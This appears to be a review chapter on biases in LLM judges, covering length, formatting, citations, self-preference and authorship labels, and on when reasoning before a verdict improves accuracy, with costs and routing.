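A judge that always picks the longer answer passes every consistency check, so finding such a preference takes a different kind of test. A bias is a steady shift in verdicts caused by something that has no bearing on quality. To test for one, a researcher changes a single feature of an answer, keeps its quality the same, and sees whether the verdict moves. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, turns the result into a score:

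*b* = P(judge prefers the version with the feature) − P(judge prefers the version without it).

If a judge picks the padded copy of an answer on 33 of 50 pairs, the original on 11 and neither on 6, *b* is 0.66 − 0.22 = 0.44. A judge that ignores padding scores 0.

A correlation between length and verdicts is much weaker evidence of bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 news articles, reasoning step by step before each verdict. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, but only 57% when every summary had to be about a tenth as long as its article. The drop may not reflect a bias toward length. The extra words in the first round may have carried extra facts, which the length limit also removed, so a judge that assessed only completeness could have produced the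 same two figures.

### When is a feature irrelevant?

Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on what the judge is supposed to assess. If the evidence for a treatment is weak, an answer saying it "will probably help" is more accurate than one saying it "will help", so the change of wording also changes the quality. A reassuring tone may make an answer better for a frightened patient but not for a database of medical facts, so tone is irrelevant only if the grading criteria exclude it.

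Citations are harder to classify as irrelevant, because a genuine source that supports a claim makes an answer better. A judge without internet access often can't tell a genuine source from an invented one, so giving citations some weight may be a reasonable policy. But an invented citation does not improve an answer, so a verdict swayed by one is still biased, even if the judge had no way of knowing it was invented.

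A judge may also prefer its own model's answers because they are better, so only the preference that exceeds the difference in quality is bias.

### Length

Studies usually manipulate answers by padding them. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, prompted a model to lengthen an answer with relevant phrases that add no new information. They compared the effect on Qwen 3 judges with and without reasoning.

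Soumik's April 2026 study tests padding on five judges from 2024 and 2025, using 50 pairs in which one answer averages 64 words and the other 178. The table shows the judges' preference for the longer answer under a plain prompt and under a prompt that requires step-by-step analysis first. It also shows their preference for markdown formatting, discussed below.

| Judge | Longer answer, plain prompt | Longer answer, step by step | Markdown, plain prompt |
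|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.68 |

Even the plain prompt asks for reasoning along with the verdict, so none of these figures is a clean test of a direct judge. With only 50 pairs, the standard error is as high as 0.14. The preference for length is clear for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and probable for Flash, but Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance.

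One rival explanation is that padding sometimes helps, since an elaboration can make a point clearer without adding a fact. The model that wrote the padded versions also sometimes made them shorter than the originals, apparently in 16 of the 50 pairs, so the score measures a preference for length more than for padding.

Soumik also cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length. All five judges preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. He concludes that a simple preference for length can't explain the results on padded answers. This follows for Claude and GPT-4o, which showed no preference for padding but still chose the complete answers. It doesn't follow for Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also choose the complete version.

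Leaderboards usually correct for length statistically instead. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how much length affects a judge's preferences and removes that effect. The corrected rates match human rankings of chatbots better than the uncorrected ones. The same paper cites a 2024 analysis that found longer answers win mostly because they contain more information. If so, the correction also removes some of the advantage that longer answers get from being more informative.

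### Formatting

To test formatting, Soumik presented the same content as markdown, with headings, lists and bold type, and as plain prose. Each of the 50 pairs appeared in both orders. Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown, and for every judge except Llama, the preference for markdown was larger than the preference for length.

The best alternative explanation for the preference for formatting is that it makes an answer easier to use. The preference was strongest on mathematics, coding and factual questions, where lists and headings help most. It was weakest on creative writing, where Claude showed no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose.

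Soumik therefore had two people, himself included, choose which version they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% for Llama, 83% for Claude, 90% for Flash and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 points either way, so the gap is convincing for Claude and the two Gemini models but marginal for Llama. Two readers can't show what most readers want, especially since these two agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

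### Which remedies helped

Soumik compared nine set-ups, including the plain baseline. The main remedies were:

- asking twice with the answers swapped, and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree
- scoring each answer on five criteria
- analysing the answers step by step before the verdict
- combining all three

The combination worked best on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude, from 63.5% to 71.0% for Flash and from 65.0% to 69.5% for Llama, but hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Flash ended up slightly more accurate than Claude and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison, compared with Claude's 1.5 cents. The criteria alone did little for any judge, while step-by-step analysis alone raised Claude to 65.2%.

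Improving the judges' agreement did not reliably reduce their bias. The combined prompt left Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown at 0.74 and raised Claude's slightly, to 0.73. Step-by-step analysis reduced the markdown preference to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude, but increased the preference for length in four of the five judges. No remedy reduced the length preference in all five.

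Part of Flash's gain probably comes from recording more ties. People recorded a tie on 97 of the 400 pairs, while Flash recorded 17 with the plain prompt and 65 with the combined one. Claude's gain has another source, because it recorded 98 ties with the plain prompt and 50 with the combined one.

Swapping the answers had the opposite effect on LLMBar, where one answer is always better and the worse one often looks attractive:

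| Judge | One order | Swapped, tie if verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The first three losses are statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They occur because a tie always counts as wrong on LLMBar, even though one of the two opposite verdicts was right. If GPT-4o is equally accurate in both orders, its 11-point loss means it changed its verdict on about 22% of pairs, and giving half credit for each tie would remove the loss. An evaluator who needs a winner can average the two orders' probabilities, as described earlier, or break the tie with a third call.

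### Confident tone and citations

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added words of certainty or doubt to answers and found that five judges generally preferred neutral wording to both. The judges penalized doubt more than certainty. When only the worse answer contained hedges, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by 17 points. Stronger judges were less sensitive to the wording.

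Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, made the test harder by giving wrong answers an assertive tone and right answers a hesitant one. In a second test, they added invented citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the right ones plain. Each test had 500 pairs. The judges used their default reasoning, so they were not direct judges. The table gives their accuracy in percent and the effect of a prompt warning about the bias being tested.

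| Judge | Assertive wrong answers | With warning | False citations | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 78.8 | 90.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.4 | 96.0 | 71.2 | 82.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92.8 | 96.4 | 51.0 | 74.8 |

The paper gives no accuracy for the unaltered answers, so the size of each effect is uncertain. But both tests use questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and Claude was right on 99% of pairs in the first test. So ignorance can hardly explain its errors in the second, and the false citations probably lowered its accuracy there by about 20 points.

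Warning Claude beforehand worked better than asking it to check its verdict for bias afterwards. Of the 106 pairs that Claude got wrong, because of false citations or otherwise, the warning corrected 62 and the check corrected 28. When checking, Claude often identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

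Only wrong answers carried added citations, so the warning could have raised judges' scores by making them distrust every citation. The test can't show whether the warning would make judges reject good answers with genuine sources.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026), seven models assessed single claims and made more errors overall when a citation, real or invented, was added. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim made every model more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, citations reduced errors by the Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased them for the Gemma models and Phi-4. The prestige of the cited journal or venue made no difference. Because citations affect models differently, a correction that suits one judge may make another less accurate.

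### A judge's own answers

Early tests of self-preference counted how often a judge chose its own model's answer, so models that wrote better answers appeared more biased. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) corrects for this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgments that stand in for their true quality. But this method can still count a judge's factual errors as self-preference. A judge that answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia will also prefer that answer when any other model gives it.

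Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and measured the probability that it voted for that answer over a better one. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model and measured again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

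Δ = P(vote for own bad answer) − P(vote for another model's bad answer).

Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions an average probability of 62%, but it also gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Subtracting the second figure as a control reduced its measured self-preference from 62 points to 19. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same exam, self-preference fell from 35.5 points to 0.3. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this control removed 89.6% of the measured effect on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

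The main runs read the verdict directly from the token probabilities, so this is evidence about direct judges, though mostly from 2024 models. The remaining effect could still reflect quality, because one wrong answer can be better argued than another. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and the results were consistent.

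Newer models show a clearer preference for their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked the eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote them. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places closer to the top than the other seven models did. All eight favoured themselves, by between 0.32 places (Qwen3.8-27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

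Their data also show why win rates are a misleading measure of self-preference. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the others, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of the others, but that was still 0.73 places higher than the other judges ranked them.

The judges scored each answer on five criteria before ranking the answers. In a smaller run of 100 questions, they were asked only for a ranking, and the effect was almost the same, at 1.26 places. The second run is closer to direct judging, but some of these models reason internally by default, so they may still have reasoned before ranking.

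Comparing how different judges rank the same answer controls for the answer's quality but not for the judges' preferences. A model that favors thorough answers will write thorough answers and rank them highly, whoever wrote them. It is also possible that the other judges are the ones that are wrong, and doctors have not finished the review that could settle this. Either way, choosing GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge moves its own answers up by almost three places, which is a problem for anyone ranking models.

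Judges also favour answers from related models. Judges from one company placed that company's two answers 1.27 places higher than outside judges did. This average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, but the two published figures are enough to separate the parts. Let *E* be the advantage a judge gives its own answer and *S* the advantage it gives its sibling's, both relative to judges from other companies. Then

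(*E* + *S*)/2 = 1.27 and *E* − *S*/7 = 1.22,

where *S*/7 appears because one of the seven other judges is the sibling. The solution is about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its sibling's. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from something the two models share, such as style or training, and little from a model recognising its own work. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that adjusted for answer quality and still found a preference for the judge's own family. An evaluator who avoids self-preference by using a sibling model as the judge will probably remove little of it.

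Direct judges differ in whether they favor texts from their own model family. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) prompted one model from each of three companies to score 90 texts by those companies' models, returning only a number from 0 to 10. After adjustment for each judge's strictness and each writer's quality, Gemini 4 Argon scored its own family's texts 0.55 points higher and GPT-6.1 Sol scored its own 0.34 higher, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored its own 0.28 lower.

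Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored the selections. Each model had recognisable habits of choice, but self-preference disappeared after adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. That result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. With them included, a simple analysis still shows a small self-preference, while an analysis that lets the effect vary by judge shows none on average but large differences between judges. The judges also wrote short justifications and used high reasoning effort where they could. Still, the contrast with the medical study suggests that judges respond mainly to familiar writing.

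### Labels about authorship

The effect of a label is the easiest to isolate, because the text stays the same. In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was "your own" or came from "another language model". The "your own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not it was true. In a repeat with research proposals, it raised the overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

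In the medical study, by contrast, naming the actual models reduced self-preference by 0.09 places, to 1.15. Hiding names therefore does not remove a preference based on the text.

Popov's first experiment tests how author labels affect judges that return only a number. He took four documents he had written and changed only the filename, so that the author appeared to be ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Sergey, Chen or nobody. Each judge scored each combination of document and filename 152 times. Compared with a human name or no name, an AI label lowered a document's score by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, and raised it by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

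The effects on some individual documents are larger than these averages. Sonnet gave one text 0.75 points more when the filename named Claude instead of a rival, and gave another 0.56 points less. Argon gave "Chen" 0.24 points more than "Sergey" on one document and 0.35 points less on another, differences that nearly cancel out when averaged. In the study of 90 texts, the part of the label effect that was constant across documents made up about 63% of the total for Sol and Argon but only 18% for Sonnet.

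The rival explanation is that any small change to a prompt can move a score, whatever the change means. This fits the way the effect of author labels varies between documents. It fits less well with the consistent gap in the larger study, where all three judges scored texts with human names 0.11 to 0.13 points higher than the same texts with AI labels. The effect also depends on how the judge receives the label. In a small check with one document, the Claude label raised Sonnet's score by 0.69 when the filename was part of the prompt and lowered it by 0.28 when the model opened an uploaded file.

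Verdicts shift more in pairwise tests with labels. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" between two pieces of creative writing moved GPT-4o's verdicts by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 22. The judges, which also wrote rationales, ranked sources in the order expert, human, language model, unknown.

People also favour text labelled as human-written, but less strongly than models do. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people and AI models chose which of two passages better matched a literary style, first with true authorship labels and then with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the models' by 34.3, both towards the passage labelled as human. More neutral labels gave similar results. Both groups judged the same text on the same task, so replacing the people with models would have made the bias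 worse. Removing the labels would prevent it in either group.

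## What changes when the judge reasons first

A common remedy for a direct judge's errors is to let it reason before it gives its verdict. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. A direct judge can do only a fixed amount of computation before its verdict.
2. Some comparisons need several checks, each of which depends on the result of the one before.
3. Writing out steps gives the judge more computation and lets it build on its earlier results.
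4. Reasoning first should therefore make verdicts more accurate on those comparisons.

The cost formulas that Jayarao and colleagues use show what the fixed amount depends on. Take a network with *N* layers, a width of *d* and an expansion ratio of *r*, which describes how much each layer widens internally. Reading a prompt of *L* tokens takes about

*N*[(4 + 2*r*)*Ld*² + 2*dL*²]

arithmetic operations. The only property of the prompt in this formula is its length, so a pair of answers with a subtle error gets no more computation than an equally long pair with an obvious one. Any chain of checks also has to fit into *N* layers, because each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. Writing *T* more tokens adds about

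*N*[(4 + 2*r*)*Td*² + 2*d*(*LT* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2)]

operations, and each new token goes back in at the bottom of the network. With 40 layers, 200 written tokens allow a chain of up to 8,000 layer steps instead of 40.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from JudgeBench. The problem is to find how many times 7 divides 50!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The correct count is eight, because there are seven multiples of 7 and one of them, 49, contains 7 twice. One of the two answers missed the extra 7. With reasoning off, the judge preferred that answer for its detailed explanation. With reasoning on, it did the calculation and chose the other.

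### Objections

A judge can make many comparisons without a chain of checks. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers differ on whether iron oxide or copper oxide makes Mars look red. The judge chose correctly both with and without reasoning first, so the reasoning only added computation.

A larger model can also do more in a single pass. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking mode raised accuracy on RewardBench's easy Chat pairs by 19 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, 7 points for a 1.7-billion one and 1 point for a 4-billion one. Without thinking, each model's computation was still fixed, but the largest model had enough for these pairs.

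Reasoning in writing can also cause a judge to make mistakes, because each step builds on the ones before it. Zhang and colleagues describe a medical question about testing vibration sense with a tuning fork. The judge picked the right answer with reasoning off. With reasoning on, it reviewed answer A first, accepted A's choice of option I, and then marked answer B down for choosing option D. It also criticized B on irrelevant points, such as which arm to test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to those points, but accepting option I before reviewing B probably contributed more.

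Extra computation helps only if the model can carry out the checks. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored below 50% on both Chat Hard and Safety, with or without thinking.

These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. Reasoning should help most when a comparison needs several checks that depend on one another, and the model can do each check separately but not all of them in one pass.

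### Asking for steps and training for them

An ordinary model asked to explain its verdict first usually writes a few sentences comparing the answers. A reasoning model, which has been trained on problems with checkable solutions, writes a very different kind of text before its verdict. It may try an approach, find a mistake and start again.

The evidence that prompting a judge to reason first makes it more reliable is weak. GPT-4o judged 20 more JudgeBench pairs correctly when it first wrote its own answer and an analysis, but step-by-step prompts barely helped in Verma and colleagues' tests of tool-calling plans. Short explanations can make scores less accurate by narrowing their distribution, as described earlier.

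Training has larger effects, but they are harder to isolate:

| Comparison | What changes | What else may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One model, two prompts | A short rationale before the verdict | The wording of the prompt |
| One model, thinking mode on and off | Often hundreds of tokens of reasoning | Sampling settings; both modes may write an explanation |
| An ordinary model and its reasoning version | The reasoning | Everything else the extra training changed |
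| One model, two effort levels | The amount of reasoning | Neither level may be direct |

Developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics, code and similar problems, not on judging, so experiments are needed to find out whether the skill carries over.

### Thinking mode on and off

Jayarao and colleagues showed three Qwen 3 models each RewardBench pair in both orders. They also tried to improve the non-thinking judge in other ways, such as adding solved examples, a reference answer from a stronger model, or a rubric (a list of grading criteria). These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, in percent, with the computation relative to the plain non-thinking judge:

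| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| No thinking, three verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3 |
| No thinking, seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
| No thinking, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| No thinking, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
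| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

This is the pattern we would expect from the argument. Thinking adds 19 points on both Reasoning, which consists of mathematics and code, and Chat Hard, where the worse answer often looks attractive, but only 1 point on Chat. Extra computation isn't enough by itself. Combining three verdicts triples the computation but adds less than 2 points in any category, because each verdict starts from scratch.

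The reference answer similarly helps by giving the judge the result of work it would otherwise have to do. On Reasoning, it closes almost half of the gap to thinking mode. The computation figures don't include the computation needed to produce the reference answer.

Safety is the exception, since a rubric without thinking beats thinking alone by nearly 8 points. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because safety verdicts depend on following a policy, which a checklist spells out. But they wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, and these rubrics give away much of the answer. The rubric for dangerous requests requires a refusal, and the one for harmless requests that sound dangerous penalizes refusals. In practice, a large part of the judge's job is working out which kind of request it faces. The 95.3% therefore overstates what a general safety rubric would achieve. The table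 also doesn't show how well a judge would do with both thinking and a rubric.

Thinking also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. On Chat Hard, the thinking judge alone was right in 22.5% of cases, and the non-thinking judge alone in 4.0%. On Chat the shares were 2.7% and 1.8%, so new errors offset most of those that thinking fixed. In a smaller test covering 23 languages, thinking raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, again with no gain on Chat.

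The non-thinking judge probably wrote a short explanation as well as a verdict. Thinking mode used about four to seven times as much computation to generate text. The experiment therefore compares a judge that writes a little with one that writes much more, and the gain over a verdict-only judge could be larger or smaller than the one measured.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had the same unmodified Qwen3-8B choose between two answers, either directly or after reasoning. Its choices matched those of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on 79.8% of pairs without reasoning and 85.0% with it. Because gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length before choosing, its choices may favour a judge that does the same.

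### Which subjects gain

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, with and without reasoning first. Reasoning helped most on mathematics and code, where it also took the least additional compute for each point gained. It helped little on safety and knowledge, and sometimes made results worse. This makes sense for knowledge, because a judge that doesn't know a fact usually can't derive it by writing more.

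Here too, the non-reasoning judge was told to give "a short explanation" before its verdict, while the reasoning judge was told to give "an explanation". The small gains from reasoning on safety and knowledge therefore don't show that a judge can skip the explanation entirely on those subjects.

Larger models left fewer cases in which switching modes could help, but the overall gain from reasoning did not shrink steadily with size. Reasoning raised accuracy by 8.4 points for the smallest model (from 70.0% to 78.4%), 4.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model (from 82.0% to 86.5%) and 5.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter model (from 82.2% to 87.9%).

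### Does reasoning make a judge less biased?

Jayarao and colleagues also measured how often the 4-billion-parameter model kept its verdict when they swapped the answers or added something irrelevant to the prompt. Consistency, in percent, is an average over the RewardBench categories they tested:

| Change | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers swapped | 83.4 | 91.3 |
| Claim that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
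| Name attached to an answer, such as ChatGPT | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| Demographic label attached to an answer | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Irrelevant sentence about an assistant | 89.2 | 93.8 |
| Worse answer padded | 73.9 | 83.5 |

They conclude that reasoning makes a judge more robust to bias. A simpler explanation is that reasoning makes the judge more accurate, and a judge that picks the right answer is less likely to change its verdict. The results by category support this. In the Reasoning category, consistency after a swap rose from 76.4% to 96.4%, almost exactly matching the rise in accuracy. On Chat, where accuracy hardly changed, it was 95.3% in both modes. Thinking lowered consistency on Chat Hard by 2 points when the prompt named an answer's author.

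This would also explain why Soumik's step-by-step prompt increased the preference for longer answers in four of five judges. Reasoning can reveal an error in an answer, but when both answers are correct, a judge biased toward long answers can use its reasoning to argue for the longer one.

### Scoring translations and summaries

Matching human ratings is a different task from finding an error. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) compares reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts as judges of translations and news summaries. DeepSeek-R1 is DeepSeek V3 with further training to reason. The table shows how closely the models' scores tracked human ones, measured by rank correlation for summaries and ordinary correlation for translations.

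| What the judge scored | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary: coherence | 0.462 | 0.381 |
| Summary: consistency with the article | 0.331 | 0.565 |
| Summary: relevance | 0.446 | 0.303 |
| Summary: fluency | 0.356 | 0.157 |
| Translation: English to German | 0.490 | 0.364 |
| Translation: Hebrew to English | 0.394 | 0.398 |
| Translation: Chinese to English | 0.512 | 0.441 |

R1 is clearly better on only one measure, consistency, which requires checking the summary's claims against the article. It is worse on coherence, relevance and fluency, which depend more on an overall impression. These results fit the argument well, but those of the other models fit it less well. After training on R1's reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved on consistency, while the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models got worse.

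Comparing R1 with V3 does not isolate the effect of reasoning. On translations, every model had to list the errors before scoring, so V3 also wrote an analysis. R1's training may also have changed how it scores in ways unrelated to reasoning. OpenAI's o3-mini avoids the second problem because the same model can be tested at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort raised its correlation on English-to-German translations from 0.471 to 0.577 but made no difference to its scores on summaries. In most of the other models, the length of the reasoning had little or no relation to the quality of the score.

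Changing the task can even reverse the result for the same two models. The 8-billion-parameter Llama trained on R1's reasoning did worse than the original on summaries and translations. When Zhang and colleagues used the same pair as judges on data that included mathematics and code, the reasoning version scored 79.9% and the original 67.3%.

### Grading mathematics

*Rethinking LLM Judges*, a 2026 study of human-graded math competition problems, found that free-form reasoning often made grades less consistent and had no significant effect on their agreement with human grades, even though mathematics should be where reasoning helps most. Reasoning in a prescribed structure did better and often improved agreement compared with a prompt that asked for no steps. This was clearest for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1. Since R1 reasons regardless of the prompt, its result mainly shows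 how directing the reasoning affects grades, not whether reasoning itself helps.

The most dependable method was to ask the judge, in a single request, to compare the student's solution with a reference answer. It ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them. Elaborate procedures, including debates between models, did worse than simpler ones.

This is consistent with the large gains on mathematics described above, which came from choosing between two answers, where a single error can be enough to rule one out. A grade also depends on how much credit a partly correct proof deserves, and a judge can't learn how strict the human graders were by reasoning more.

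Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave every judge a reference solution and compared its pass-or-fail decisions with those of experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts on 84.0% of 200 proofs at both default and high effort, although high effort cost four times as much. But effort made a large difference for the open model GPT-OSS-120B. The best cheap models matched the frontier models, whereas earlier work without reference solutions had found them about 10% less accurate. Grayzel suggests that having a reference solution leaves the judge with less work to do.

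### Current models at different effort levels

In late 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 as judges in *OSWorld-Pro*, with reasoning settings from none to the maximum. Each judge read a record of an AI agent using a computer, often with hundreds of screenshots. For every step, it had to identify the subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The table shows the percentage of subgoals that the judge correctly classified as completed or not by the end. Human annotators scored 95.6%.

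| Reasoning | Sol (largest) | Terra | Luna (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8 | 91.5 | 84.3 |
| Low | 89.1 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Medium | 92.9 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| High | 93.7 | 92.2 | 84.0 |
| Extra high | 93.9 | 92.6 | 87.3 |
| Maximum | 94.1 | 93.9 | 91.2 |

All three models did best at maximum effort, but Terra did better with no reasoning than with low or medium effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small reasoning allowance may cut the written reasoning short, while a model with reasoning off avoids this problem by relying on its hidden layers. Chance could also explain some of these differences, but probably not Sol's 10-point gain from no reasoning to maximum effort.

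A model's size is a poor guide to how well it judges without reasoning. With reasoning off, Sol scored 8 points below Terra and cost twice as much. Even if larger models do more in one pass on average, an evaluator can't tell from size alone which of two models needs to reason.

Reasoning made Sol worse at one question, whether a subgoal was feasible. People marked subgoals as infeasible 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% for Sol without reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort, so reasoning increased Sol's existing tendency to overrate feasibility.

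Even with reasoning off, these judges wrote about 2,000 tokens of labels per task, and later labels could build on earlier ones. This lets them do more intermediate work than a direct judge choosing between A and B.

Other studies compare effort levels without switching reasoning off. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran ten current models at low and medium effort. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.1 points, and only 2% of verdicts changed. But the judges were given the correct answer, so they had little to work out. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Scalable Test Coverage Evaluation* (2025), a study of judges that assess software tests, found that moving GPT-5 from high to low effort lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and cut the cost by 70%. For a GPT-OSS model, high effort lowered accuracy by about 2 points. Since GPT-OSS-120B gained a lot from effort when grading proofs, the right setting seems to depend on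 the task as well as the model.

### What reasoning costs

Estimates of the cost vary widely because researchers count different things:

| Comparison | What it counts | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues, 4B, thinking on or off | All computation | 1.5–2.5 |
| Jayarao and colleagues, 4B, thinking on or off | Computation for writing only | 3.6–7.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 4B, reasoning on or off | Tokens | 6.3 |
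| Grayzel, Gemini 3.1 Pro, high or default effort | Money | 4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum or none | Money | 1.3 |

The first three rows describe the same size of Qwen3 model and are compatible with each other. Reading the prompt takes the same compute in both modes, so including it makes the relative increase from reasoning look smaller.

Prompt length also explains the low ratio for Sol. Suppose that an output token costs five times as much as an input token, and that a direct judge writes one token while a reasoning judge writes 500. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the reasoning judge costs (1,000 + 2,500)/(1,000 + 5), or about 3.5 times as much as the direct judge. With a prompt of 100,000 tokens, it costs only 2.5% more. Skipping the reasoning therefore saves a lot on short answers but very little on long documents or agent records.

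Small models can still use a lot of compute when they reason. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, reasoning multiplied token use by 19 for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with about 6 for the two larger ones.

### Choosing when to reason

Reasoning helps on some pairs and wastes money on others, so an evaluator could use it selectively. Asking the model whether it needs to reason doesn't work. Zhang and colleagues asked the non-reasoning judge for a one-word answer to that question before each comparison, and all three Qwen3 models output "yes" more than 99% of the time.

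They therefore trained a small separate network, called a router, to decide from the question and the two answers. If *r* is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the cost and *C* is the budget, the router solves

maximize E[*r*] subject to E[*c*] ≤ *C*.

With the two Llama models, always using the original model cost 1 unit and gave 67.3% accuracy, while always reasoning cost 4.12 units and gave 79.9%. The router reached 80.4% at a cost of 2.45 units. Choosing pairs at random for reasoning gave 73.0% at about the same cost. The router can be slightly more accurate than constant reasoning because it avoids some cases where reasoning turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

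On Jayarao and colleagues' Chat Hard pairs, a judge that always reasons first is right 78.8% of the time. A router that chose perfectly when to reason would be right whenever either mode was right, which is 82.7% of the time, so routing can add at most 3.9 percentage points. Most of its benefit therefore comes from using less computation.

A router can also fail when questions differ from those it was trained on. For example, one trained on short safety questions may exceed its compute budget on harder ones or miss the cases that need reasoning. Zhang and colleagues address this by training the router for the worst case among question mixes similar to its training data. A version that applied this worst-case approach to compute use stayed within budget on unfamiliar data but lost some accuracy.

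A simpler way to decide when to use reasoning, which neither team tested, would be to judge each pair directly in both orders and reason only when the verdicts disagree. For GPT-5.6 on JudgeBench, that would be 9.7% of pairs. But in Subramanian's test the model was wrong on 15.6% of pairs, so it must have been wrong in both orders on at least 5.9%, and this method would miss those errors.

### Judges as training rewards

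Liu and colleagues' main experiment tested what happens when a judge's scores are used to train another model. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard and trained Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned to give the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and were then rewarded for accurate scores. Because all these judges were specially trained, the results may not apply to general models.

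Reasoning and non-reasoning judges performed similarly on a fixed set of answers. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold standard, a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8, while reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters and 89.3 with 8 billion.

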